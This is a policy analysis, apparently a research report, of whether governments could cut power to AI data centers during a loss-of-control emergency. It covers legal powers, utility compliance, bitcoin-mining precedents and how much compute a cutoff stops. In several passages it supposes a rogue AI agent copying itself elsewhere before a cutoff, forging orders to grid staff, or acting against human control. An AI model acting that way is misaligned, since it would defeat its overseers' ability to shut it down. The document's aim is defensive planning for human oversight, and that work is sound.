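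A sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block the property of foreign companies and people after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. If the Treasury blocked a foreign company that owned an American data center, the local utility would generally have to stop serving it unless the Treasury gave permission. The block could take effect immediately, but the law would be poorly suited to stopping an American developer whose own model was out of control.

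The Defense Production Act of 1950 has more promising wording. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Federal regulations under the act let agencies issue directives that prohibit the use of a facility or divert it to another purpose. In principle, an agency could use such a directive to order a data center to stop operating, which would avoid the problem of backup generators.

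The same regulations reserve allocations mainly for cases where something needed for national defense is in short supply. The government could claim to need the electricity or the chips, but its legal case would be weaker if its real aim were to stop the system. In January 2001, the government used the act to make gas companies keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. That case is a better precedent for maintaining an energy supply than for cutting one off. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

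### Local officials and governors

The fastest legal power to disconnect a building often belongs to a local official. The model building codes that most American states and cities use let the building official authorize disconnecting a building to remove an immediate hazard. The official should warn the owner first if possible, but can give notice afterwards. Fire codes grant similar powers. These powers suit hazards such as a burning battery room or damaged wiring, and a court would be unlikely to treat dangerous software as a defect in the building.

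Governors have broader powers, which may weaken the claim that state officials couldn't act quickly. Under Texas law, a disaster can be the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe damage from a natural or human cause, and the statute's list includes a "cybersecurity event". After declaring a disaster, the governor may commandeer or use private property if necessary to cope with it, though the state may owe compensation. The governor could try to use that power to take control of a data center and its generators.

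Whether this would work is uncertain. The legal power is easiest to defend if the agent is attacking hospitals in Texas. If the computers are in Texas but all the victims are elsewhere, the developer could argue that Texas faces no disaster. Other states' laws differ, so the same emergency might be easier to stop in one state than another. Colgan and colleagues are probably right that officials can't count on these powers, but that doesn't mean no state official could act.

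### Going to court

Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. A judge can grant one in hours if the government has its evidence ready, knows which site to shut down, and has a legal basis for the case.

The US government has used civil courts against dangerous software before. In April 2011, the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used for fraud. The order allowed the government to replace the network's control servers and send infected computers a command that stopped the malicious program. The government relied in part on a statute that lets it seek an injunction against ongoing fraud.

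The consulting fees in the Brown scenario look like fraud too, but fraud requires intent. If no human intended the agent to deceive anyone, the government might struggle to show that a person had broken the law. It could argue instead that the data center had become a public nuisance. Once the deployer knew about the harm and left the system running, the claim that nobody intended it would be much less persuasive.

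A court order has a practical advantage over a grid disconnection because it can require the data center's operator to turn off the computers. In the earlier 50-megawatt example, backup power extended the time to bind to 48 hours. If a court took 24 hours to issue an order, instead of the five in that example, and the operator obeyed within an hour, the computing would stop after 25 hours. This route would be slower only if the court took more than 47 hours.

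That calculation assumes the operator cooperates. If it refused, the judge could impose fines and send federal marshals to enforce the order. Prosecutors might also get a warrant to seize the servers, but they would need probable cause to believe the machines were connected with a crime. If the government could not reach the operator, it could ask the judge to order the utility to help.

The All Writs Act, a federal law from 1789, might allow a federal judge to order a utility to cut a data center's power. In 1977, the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the law to make a telephone company help federal agents record the numbers dialed from a suspect's telephone. But in 2016, a federal judge in New York refused to use it to make Apple unlock an iPhone. The government's argument is helped by the fact that a utility can open a breaker more easily than Apple could defeat its own security.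 However, the utility could object that disconnecting a colocation building would affect tenants who had nothing to do with the case.

Colgan and colleagues make a good case that the courts are the most realistic route when a company refuses to act. Whether they are fast enough depends on the AI system. A delay of a day or two is short if officials want to stop a training run, but Heatmap points out that a rogue agent could use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

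### Britain, Germany and the United Arab Emirates

British electricity law has some of the same limits as American law. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers restrict the supply or use of electricity in an emergency, but the emergency has to affect fuel or electricity supplies. The Electricity Act 1989 also lets them direct electricity companies to mitigate a civil emergency, which means one likely to disrupt electricity supplies.

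Unlike the United States, Britain has a national emergency law that covers most kinds of serious harm, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption of health services. The Act lets the government make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or confiscate property. The government normally acts through the King and his advisers, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would risk serious damage. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing powers must be insufficient. They lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them.

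An AI agent that was disabling hospitals would probably qualify. Ministers could order both the utility and the data center to stop supplying power to the data center's computers, so one set of regulations could cover the grid connection and the generators. The main uncertainty is whether the government would be willing to use these powers, since it chose not to even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

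Germany gives a similar task to the police and local public-order authorities. State police laws generally allow them to take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. They normally have to act against whoever is responsible for the danger, such as the data center's operator. If that won't work in time, they can require help from someone who isn't responsible, which could include the utility. An objection in court doesn't automatically suspend an urgent police measure. Because the danger has to be concrete, this power would be more useful against an agent that was already attacking hospitals than against a training run that might produce a dangerous model months later.

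The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, and to fine developers that don't comply, but it doesn't give the Commission authority over a data center's electricity supply.

In the United Arab Emirates, the formal division of powers probably matters less. Abu Dhabi is the site of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the local company building it. State-controlled companies dominate the emirate's electricity and gas supply. If the rulers wanted to stop the cluster, they could go directly to the utility, the fuel supplier and the builder without first asking a court to decide which authority was in charge.

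An outside government would have to persuade those same rulers to cut the power. The United States cannot order a utility in Abu Dhabi to disconnect a data center, but it has controlled exports of the advanced chips the cluster needs. If the host country wants the project to continue, a chip embargo may be easier to impose than a power cut.

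## Would utilities and grid operators carry out the order?

Utilities answer to the government where they operate, so whether they would cut the power depends first on what that government wants. It may want the cutoff, or it may back the project while outsiders want to stop it. The data center may also be in a third country that neither runs the project nor objects to it.

### Who controls the switch

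A host government can order the people who operate the breakers to disconnect a data center, but foreign governments can't, so a project with its host's support is the hardest kind to cut off. The substation, power lines, control room and most of the power plants are inside the host's territory. Washington has no authority over the utility that supplies Huawei's site at Horinger, and Beijing has none over the utility in Memphis.

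Nvidia designs most AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. A few governments can therefore withhold chips from another country without help from anyone there. About four-fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, and both governments support their own developers. A foreign government that wanted to stop one of the largest projects would usually have no electricity supply to withhold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten rival projects with sabotage instead, in a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence.

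Imported electricity is an exception. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, describes a law that makes cryptocurrency miners buy power from abroad, which in practice means from Russia. He warns that this would give Russia leverage over Kazakhstan. Such leverage is weaker if the host country has other supplies. In May 2022, Russia stopped exporting electricity to Finland with a day's notice. Those exports had covered about a tenth of Finnish demand, but Finland replaced them with Swedish imports and power from its own plants. A host country that lost some of its imports could also give the data center priority over other customers.

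A third country hosting the data center is easier to persuade than a rival, because it would lose an investment and some rent, while a rival would lose its own AI program. Outsiders could offer compensation, or threaten to restrict trade or future chip supplies. Even a quick negotiation would probably add days to the time needed to issue the order. If the developer's home government wants the cutoff, it can often order the developer to stop without going through the host country. The United States could order OpenAI, an American company, to stop using the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, and would need the local utility only if OpenAI refused or had lost control.

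### From the government to the control room

Even when the host wants the cutoff, its order has to reach the person who can open the breaker. Under the 2026 U.S. emergency orders, PJM's instructions would pass through transmission owners and local utilities. PJM (2026) says it would move data centers to backup power only after using all its available generation and other ways of managing demand, but before lowering the voltage or manually shedding load.

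These orders are better evidence of speed than of obedience, because the grid operators asked for them. PJM wanted to move data centers to backup power so that it wouldn't have to cut off homes. The government had also prepared for the orders. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had suggested the idea publicly in December and his department told grid officials before the storm to be ready to use it. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* adds that the department had worked on the program for several months. An order to disconnect a campus because of what its computers were doing would come without that preparation.

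The government could save time by sending the order straight to the utility and telling the grid operator at the same time, so that the operator could adjust generation. The switching itself takes minutes. Control room staff can open most large breakers remotely, although a big campus usually has more than one line and the utility has to disconnect them all.

Control-room staff already practice cutting off customers to protect the grid. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, ERCOT ordered Texas utilities to shed more than 10,000 megawatts, ten times the demand of a one-gigawatt campus. They did so in under an hour, fast enough to save the grid. American reliability rules give operators the authority to shed load without waiting for a manager's approval. But an order to shed load specifies only how many megawatts to drop, and the utility chooses which customers to disconnect under its own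 plans. Staff would almost certainly refer an order to disconnect one named company for a reason unrelated to the grid to a manager, and then to a lawyer.

### Reasons to obey and reasons to wait

A utility needs a license or franchise to operate, and the regulators who grant it also set its prices, so few utilities would want to defy the state government in an emergency. Mandatory reliability standards also require utilities to follow the instructions of the body that oversees their part of the grid, and FERC can fine them more than $1 million a day for a violation. The standards make exceptions for instructions that would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal to carry out, and a cautious utility might cite the exception for illegal instructions to justify waiting for legal advice.

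Lost revenue is a weaker reason to hesitate than it seems. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, the daily consumption of a one-gigawatt site brings in

24,000,000 × $0.06 = $1.44 million a day

The utility would save much of that by generating or buying less power. The developer would lose $27 to $33 million in revenue a day, about 20 times as much as the utility, based on Thomas's estimate of $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Utilities' published terms usually protect them from paying for customers' lost profits, but a developer losing that much would challenge the protection in court.

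Even an ordinary load-shedding order can lead to years of litigation. After the 2021 storm, Texans sued both ERCOT and the utilities that had carried out its instructions. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT had immunity, but claims against the utilities were still in court two years later. A government that wanted quick compliance could promise to cover the utility's legal costs or get a court order requiring it to comply.

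Contracts could remove some of the doubt in advance. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, advises cities to approve a data center's power supply only if they keep the right to curb it or shut it off. The institute's *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies* describes how state legislators in PJM's region wanted new data centers to accept interruptible service and technology companies resisted. Such a clause would help in a heat wave, but it would have to cover other dangers explicitly to be much use against a rogue AI system.

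While Texas legislators were debating Senate Bill 6, the data center industry lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could turn off a site's grid power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. In the earlier example, that notice would lengthen the time to bind from 48 hours to 72, or from six hours to 30 for a site without backup power.

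The risk to other customers is a more legitimate reason for caution. Inside Climate News reports that the industry worries about disconnecting data centers that serve hospitals, emergency services and banks. A utility can see how much power a building draws but not what the computers inside are doing. A smaller data center may also share its line with homes and shops. A large training campus usually has its own substation, so disconnecting it would affect fewer bystanders.

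Finally, the staff may doubt that the order is genuine. On 6 September 2022, during a heat wave, California's grid operator told utilities to prepare for load shedding. Staff serving several small cities mistook this for an order to cut power and disconnected tens of thousands of customers. The rules for operators already require anyone who receives a spoken instruction to repeat it back, which catches misunderstandings but doesn't prove who is calling. In a loss-of-control emergency, control-room staff would have good reason to suspect a forged message, and the AI system might be able to produce one. Staff could verify the order in a few minutes by calling back on a known number, provided it was agreed beforehand who is entitled to give it.

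These hesitations matter most at sites with the least backup power. If a utility's lawyers spend six hours reviewing the order, the site with 42 hours of diesel shuts down 54 hours after the order instead of 48. A site that shuts down as soon as it loses grid power does so after 12 hours instead of six.

### Cutting the load in stages

Grid operators also have a technical reason to hesitate, because suddenly losing a very large customer can disturb the whole network. After the July 2026 event in Virginia, Owens (2026) argued in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy must address how data centers behave on the grid as well as what they cost.

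The Virginia measurements suggest that cutting off one campus would be manageable. In the 2024 and 2026 accidents, the frequency rose by only two to three hundredths of a hertz for each gigawatt of demand lost, which the eastern grid can absorb easily. Texas has a much smaller grid, and ERCOT's engineers have estimated that it can lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once before the frequency passes their preferred limit of 60.4 hertz. High voltage near the site would probably be the more immediate problem on either grid, as it was in Virginia.

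A planned cutoff has the advantage that operators know it is coming. They can turn down nearby power plants, switch off equipment that raises the voltage, and reduce the load in steps. If a site draws P megawatts, each step removes s megawatts, and operators wait w minutes between steps, the staging adds

added time = (P ÷ s − 1) × w

Shutting down a one-gigawatt campus in four steps of 250 megawatts, ten minutes apart, takes 30 minutes longer than cutting all its power at once. Disconnecting four gigawatts in steps of 500 megawatts at the same interval adds 70 minutes. Ten minutes should be long enough for each step, since operators in July 2026 rebalanced the grid in nine minutes after a much larger loss.

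A half-hour delay makes little difference at a campus with 42 hours of backup fuel. Without backup power, a staged cutoff would still stop a quarter of the computing at the first step, so it would begin to take effect as soon as an unstaged one.

Cutting the power in steps is harder to carry out than to plan. A campus with two redundant lines can run on either one, so it would lose no load until both were opened, and then it would lose all of it. To remove only part of the load, the utility has to disconnect separate buildings or substations one at a time, or ask the data center's operator to turn down the computers. A partial disconnection might also cause the site's own equipment to move the rest of the load to backup power. An operator who cooperates can reduce the load smoothly, but the government could then ask for a complete shutdown instead.

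### Four precedents

Governments have ordered electricity cutoffs for reasons ranging from financial policy to loud parties. The table compares three of these orders with a case where utilities failed to follow instructions.

| Place | Order | Disconnection | Interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 19 August 2020 | 19 August | Same day | Immediate |
| Sichuan, China | 18 June 2021 | Midnight on 20 June | About two days | High among registered mines |
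| Kazakhstan | 21 January 2022 | 24 January | Three days | Incomplete, with farms still closing in March |
| Northern India | Repeated instructions in July 2012 | Too little to prevent a blackout | None | Poor |

### Sichuan and the fall in Bitcoin's computing

Bitcoin mines are the closest match to AI campuses, because both are warehouses of specialized computers that use large amounts of electricity. Miners earn bitcoins by running calculations that secure the currency's network. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing rate, called the hash rate, from how quickly it produces new blocks of transactions. The hash rate is therefore a public measure of whether the computers themselves stopped, which was not available for the Virginia accidents.

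China's national government called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining on 21 May 2021. Several provinces acted before Sichuan, which had abundant hydropower and was one of the country's main mining regions. On Friday, 18 June, two Sichuan agencies told local governments and state-owned power companies to shut down 26 suspected mines by Sunday. CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* includes a translation of the notice, which also required power companies to search for other mines among their customers, cut them off immediately and report by 25 June. The agencies held local governments responsible for the results and told the utilities to enforce the order "without any discount".

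The power companies had a financial reason to resist. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* explains that most of the 26 mines were in industrial parks that the province had set up to use surplus hydropower. These mines had registered with the government and paid the state grid extra for a stable supply. Registration made them easy to find, and they were the first to lose power. Mines that bought electricity privately from small hydropower plants were harder to reach.

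The state companies appear to have obeyed on time. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that power to all mines in the province stopped at midnight on Sunday. Some mines had stopped earlier. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* reports that the network was running at about 111 exahashes (billions of billions of calculations) per second on 19 June, down from a weekly average of 127 before the order. A pool run by a Sichuan mining company had lost 46% of its computing power in 24 hours.

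By early July, the weekly average hash rate had fallen to about 90, half its record of 180 before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash*. The drop from 127 to 90, nearly 30%, is a rough upper limit on the effect of Sichuan's order, because other provinces were also closing mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 on 27 June, but single-day estimates are noisy because blocks arrive at random. Fortune (2021) reports an estimate that more than 70% of mining capacity went offline in one week in June.

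The cutoff took two days from the provincial order and 30 days from the national announcement. Officials used some of the four weeks between the two to prepare. Early in June, Sichuan's energy bureau met the power companies to ask how many mines they supplied and how a shutdown would affect the hydropower business. A government planning a similar cutoff would underestimate the time it needs if it counted only the last two days.

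### Where the miners went

The Bitcoin network recovered within about six months. Forkast puts the hash rate at 180.5 exahashes per second by then, almost exactly its level in May. The network pays out roughly the same number of bitcoins however many computers are running, so when miners in one country stop, the others each earn a larger share. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) points out that this makes mining more profitable wherever it is still legal, and that the computing should eventually return unless the price of bitcoin falls for good.

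Many machines did move. The head of sales at a large Kazakh mining company told Estecahandy that he received dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for somewhere to plug in their machines, and trucks full of processors crossed the border. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that mining in the United States grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 the following January. But The Block notes that North American miners were also receiving new machines they had ordered the year before, so the recovery in the total overstates how much Chinese equipment was running again elsewhere.

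Some of the mining never left China. The Cambridge researchers' figures for the country fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. The researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They think many miners had kept working and disguised their location through foreign internet connections. The miners who stayed tended to run small, scattered sites, often on off-grid electricity.

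### Kazakhstan's powerful miners

Kazakhstan soon had more cryptocurrency mining than its grid could support. The state-owned grid operator, KEGOC, canceled miners' supply from 24 January 2022 until the end of the month in a memo dated 21 January, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). KEGOC confirmed the cutoff to Bloomberg. According to Crowdfund Insider (2022), the head of a miners' association said the cutoff had begun around 17 January, and miners complained that KEGOC was scapegoating them. A major blackout still struck the region on 25 January.

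Stopping the official supply did not stop all the mining. The energy ministry and the police spent five days in February shutting sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts. By 15 March, 53 days after the memo, the authorities had closed 106 farms. The owners of 55 cooperated, and the other 51 had been using undeclared or stolen electricity. Estecahandy cites a government claim that the closures cut daily consumption by 600 megawatt-hours. That equals only 25 megawatts of continuous demand, which is hard to reconcile with the 202 megawatts of capacity shut in February. Either many of the farms were already idle or one of the figures is wrong.

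The Cambridge data also suggest that compliance was incomplete. Kazakhstan's computing fell only about 9%, from 27.3 exahashes per second in October to 24.8 in January. If the January figure is a monthly average, a complete shutdown for the last eight days should have reduced it by about a quarter, although new machines or disguised locations could hide part of the drop.

Personal connections protected some miners. One entrepreneur told Estecahandy that officials closed her small mines because she had declared them, while undeclared mines whose owners she knew kept running. Near the city of Taraz, the owners of a mine allegedly paid employees of the regional grid and the local supplier about $3,000 in bribes. Alexander Klebanov, an oligarch who owned power plants and distribution networks in the north, had his companies connect mines to the grid, sometimes without telling the workers what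 the buildings were. A utility whose owner also owns the computers is unlikely to disconnect them unless the state forces it to.

The Kazakh state did enforce power cuts in 2022. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* reports that even relatives of people in power lost their electricity. But the best-known owners, including Klebanov and a brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, belonged to a circle that the new president was already stripping of its assets. Their case shows that a government can cut off powerful people it wants to weaken, but it is little evidence of whether a government would cut off a project it wants to succeed.

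### Party houses and an ignored instruction

In 2020, Los Angeles disconnected a utility customer for a reason unrelated to electricity, as an order against a dangerous AI system would require. On 5 August, Mayor Eric Garcetti announced that he would disconnect properties that broke COVID-19 rules by holding large parties. Police visited a house in the Hollywood Hills on 8 and 14 August and left a warning and then a final notice. On 19 August, Garcetti authorized the city's utility to disconnect the house, and crews did so the same day without meeting anyone or hearing any objection, according to CNN's *Los Angeles mayor shuts off utilities at Hollywood Hills ‘party house’*.

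Disconnecting the house took hours, but it happened two weeks after the announcement and five days after the final notice. Schrank (2020), in *Los Angeles Cuts Power To A Home*, found that the city had disconnected only one house by 26 August. Audacy's *LA Mayor Authorizes LADWP to Shut Off Power* reports that it later cut off at least one more, in the Cahuenga Pass. A rented party house lacks the legal department and 330 diesel generators that a data center developer can have, so the case is better evidence of the utility's obedience to its mayor than of how a developer would respond.

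Utilities may not fully follow a grid operator's instructions, as happened in India in 2012. That July, several northern states were drawing more electricity than their schedules allowed, and grid operators repeatedly told them to reduce demand. Blackouts followed on 30 and 31 July, and the second left more than 600 million people without power. The official inquiry listed the states' inadequate response among the causes. State governments controlled the local utilities and had political reasons to keep their own customers supplied.

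An American utility could face a similar conflict if a governor ordered it to disconnect a data center campus that the federal government wanted to keep running. The utility might wait for a court to decide which government it had to obey.

### How a frontier AI campus differs from a mine

The mining cutoffs hit an industry that both governments had come to regard as a nuisance. A frontier AI campus is more likely to have support from senior officials, since governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. President Trump opposed even a voluntary slowdown in 2026. Developers would also fight a cutoff, since they already object to milder measures. When Texas regulators were drafting rules for Senate Bill 6, lawyers for Crusoe, which is building Stargate Abilene, told them that a 180-day review would be unfair to projects with deadlines.

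Cryptocurrency mines usually have no backup power, so the computing stopped when Sichuan's utilities cut the supply. An AI campus with generators could keep computing until its fuel ran out. If utilities took two days to carry out the order, as in Sichuan, a campus with 42 hours of diesel would stop computing almost four days after the order was issued.

Miners are also used to interruptions, and some have contracts that pay them to switch off. In August 2023, the miner Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in power credits in Texas, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it produced that month. An AI developer with paying customers loses far more when its chips stop, and the industry's resistance to interruptible service in PJM's region suggests that few would agree to such terms.

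A large AI campus is easier to find than the small cryptocurrency mines that officials in China and Kazakhstan spent weeks looking for in factories, greenhouses and apartments. A gigawatt campus is too large to hide, and the utility that supplies it knows which lines serve it. A rogue agent running on a few rented racks would be much harder to find, like the miners who stayed behind in China.

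## How much would a successful cutoff stop, and for how long?

Once a campus has no grid power or generator fuel, the effect on the project depends on what it was using the site for and what it can still do elsewhere.

### Training a model and running one

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, all working together. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, describes how developers usually divide the work among the chips, which have to combine their results at every step. This method requires delays of only a few millionths of a second, connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware. A large campus can provide all of this, but scattered small sites can't.

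Running a finished model takes far less electricity than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, fills 1,000 gigabytes if each takes one byte. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the model. The server would draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as 11 average American homes.

Serving a finished model to the public takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its products. At the end of that year, half its compute was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and it had around a billion users.

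Cutting power to the largest campuses can stop a big training run or take a popular service offline, but it can't stop someone who has a copy of the finished model from running it on a few servers. A cutoff is therefore most effective before training ends. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise note that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter less than limits on running it.

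### How the largest projects spread their compute

No single site holds much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in early November, behind the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon built a campus for Anthropic. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, or 8% of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites it tracks.

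A site can matter much more to the developer that uses it. The table uses Epoch AI's list of individual sites, with its latest estimates or projections for autumn 2026. The last column gives the largest site's share of the computing power at the sites counted.

| Developer | Sites counted | Largest site | Largest site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 15 | Pryor, Oklahoma | 14% |
| OpenAI | 5, including 3 shared with Microsoft | Stargate Abilene | 39% |
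| Anthropic | 4, leaving out 2 shared sites | New Carlisle | 46% |
| Meta | 5 | Prometheus | 50% |
| SpaceXAI | 1, shared with Anthropic and Cursor | Colossus 2 | 100% |

These shares are rough because developers also use sites that aren't on the list. OpenAI may depend on Abilene more than the table shows if Microsoft takes much of the capacity at the sites they share. But such errors are too small to explain the difference between Google and the others. A cutoff at one site would barely slow Google, while Meta could lose half of its listed compute.

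### A project with five sites

A hypothetical project has 1.75 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, spread equally over five sites. It uses half of its compute to serve customers, 30% for experiments and 20% for one large training run. The table shows how many sites' worth of compute each activity gets if the project protects the training run first and its experiments second.

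| Activity | All five sites | One site lost | Four sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiments | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Serving customers | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Losing one site removes 20% of the project's compute but does not reduce its research. Even if the training run was at that site, the project can resume it elsewhere from a saved checkpoint. The whole loss comes out of the compute that serves customers, which falls by 40%.

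After losing four sites, the project can still finish the training run, but it has to give up its experiments and all its customer revenue. Alternatively, it could stop training and use the last site to serve 40% of the original demand. If the site's chips were all B200s, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s, the site would have around 17,000 servers that could each hold the trillion-parameter model.

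Another way to measure the loss is to ask how long ago the project had only this much compute:

setback = D × log2(1 ÷ share remaining)

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so its doubling time, D, is six months. Losing one site sets the project back two months, and losing four sets it back 14. The 350,000 H100-equivalents left after losing four sites are slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was already one of the leading developers.

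Moving work is often harder than the example suggests. A training run with two months left on three sites would need at least six months on one. The engineers would also have to divide the model differently to suit the new hardware, and the chips might not match. Amazon's sites use its own Trainium chips, for instance, while Colossus 1 uses Nvidia's, so Anthropic would have to adapt its software to move a run from one to the other.

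The project might, however, rent computing power elsewhere, as it might under an embargo. It would then only have to move its data, whereas Bitcoin miners had to truck their machines out of China.

### Is shutting down data centers enough?

Barnett and colleagues argue that if AI systems are contained in data centers, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward." This is easy to defend for a training run, because the run needs a large site and officials can block the site's electricity and fuel. Ensuring that the systems are contained in data centers is harder. In the same paper, they warn that finding every computer that runs a rogue system could be very difficult or even impossible.

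Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an off switch often works. They argue that it can still fail, because people may not recognize the danger in time, trace it to computers they can reach, or stop it without creating a worse hazard.

Copies are the most serious problem. If a finished model is already running at a second site, cutting power to the first only reduces the number of copies. A system that can move before officials carry out the order would escape it, as Colgan and colleagues also concede in the Brown paper. And stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a payment or breaking into a network.

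Some of the copies or chips may be abroad. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have about two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Orders to American utilities could shut down every OpenAI site in the United States and still leave Stargate UAE running.

Officials may not know where all the computers are. In late 2025, 13 of the largest American sites held only about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. OpenAI was then using four of the sites on Epoch's list, which together had about 980,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Microsoft used none of that capacity, more than 40% of OpenAI's estimated total must have been elsewhere. A cooperative developer could tell the government where the rest was. The problem is worse for foreign governments, and when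 the developer has lost track of its own system.

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and concentrating AI chips in a few registered sites. They rate the first two as technically ready and expect the third to take significant effort. These measures would make their condition easier to meet, but governments would have to put them in place before an emergency.

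Officials might respond to uncertainty by disconnecting many more sites. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects that an incident too big for one data center would probably involve far more than two or three. He offers no data for this, but it follows from the way copies spread. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks need up to 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity. Disconnecting them all would remove 12 to 16 gigawatts of demand and leave many smaller sites running. That is three to four times as much demand as the Virginia accident of July 2026 removed, though spread across several grids.

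### Services that people depend on

Stopping a system can also be technically easy but do so much harm that no one wants to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a company can keep the authority to switch a system off and still have no workable way to operate without it. If a hospital uses an AI service to schedule operations, it needs staff who can take over or a second supplier whose computers are somewhere else. Such alternatives make a cutoff less harmful and more credible.

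Other users of the site lose their computing too. A cutoff aimed at SpaceXAI's work at Colossus 2 would also stop Anthropic's and that of Cursor, which makes a programming tool. If the target uses a share u of a site, then for every unit of its computing that the cutoff stops, other users lose

(1 − u) ÷ u

For each unit of power cut from the target, other users lose nothing at a campus with a single user, one unit if the target uses half the site, and 19 units if it rents 5% of a shared building. The same government order can therefore be reasonable for a training campus and excessive for a colocation data center, where the operator could shut down the target's racks alone.

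A power cut can also destroy evidence. Investigators may need to know what a system was doing and whether it had copied itself, and some of that evidence may exist only in the servers' memory, which is erased when the power fails. They then have to restore power to some of the equipment to examine what is left. If there is time, a shutdown by the operator could preserve more.

### Easy to lift, hard to keep up

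A utility can reconnect a site in minutes, and the operator can usually bring at least part of it back within hours. The chips are still there, and so are the saved models. The project loses computing only for as long as the cutoff lasts:

computing lost = share of compute stopped × duration

If one of the five sites is dark for 30 days, the project loses as much computing as all five do in six days.

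A project that loses power may come back with more chips than it had before. If new chips keep arriving and its fleet doubles every seven months, it will have 81% more compute after six months with no power at all. It could then do all the computing it missed in less than four months, although other work would have to wait. Few developers would keep installing chips at a site without power, so recovery would probably be slower.

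Reversibility makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Suppose a cutoff costs C, and without it a system would cause harm H with probability p. If the cutoff would prevent all of that harm, it is worth making when

p > C ÷ H

A one-gigawatt campus earns about $30 million a day, on the estimate used earlier. If the possible harm is $10 billion, a two-day cutoff that costs $60 million is justified if the probability of that harm is at least 0.6%. A six-month cutoff costs about $5.5 billion, so the probability would have to be at least 55%. Losses to other users would raise both thresholds. Officials could therefore start with a short cutoff, investigate, and extend it only if the evidence got stronger.

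Being able to restore power quickly also helps the government negotiate. It can offer to turn the electricity back on immediately in return for an inspection or a new safeguard, and cut it again if the developer breaks its promise. Lifting an embargo is a weaker reward, because the developer still has to buy, receive and install the chips.

The developer may decide to wait, however, because it knows that its chips and models will survive the cutoff and that the government will lose political support each day as customers complain and rival developers move ahead. If the government gives in, it has gained only the time that the cutoff lasted. A threat of another cutoff will also be weaker if the developer has bought generators in the meantime.

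Lifting a cutoff too early is more dangerous if the AI system itself was the threat, because restoring the power recreates the original danger. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, from a system that works against human control. An accident calls for something like a circuit breaker, which stops the process and allows a quick restart once someone has fixed the fault. He also suggests restarting the computers in a limited "safe mode" for checks first. Against a hostile system, he argues, officials should keep the restrictions in place until they have verified that it is no longer a threat. If nobody can verify this, a cutoff that takes hours to reverse could last for months.

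### Preparing for a cutoff

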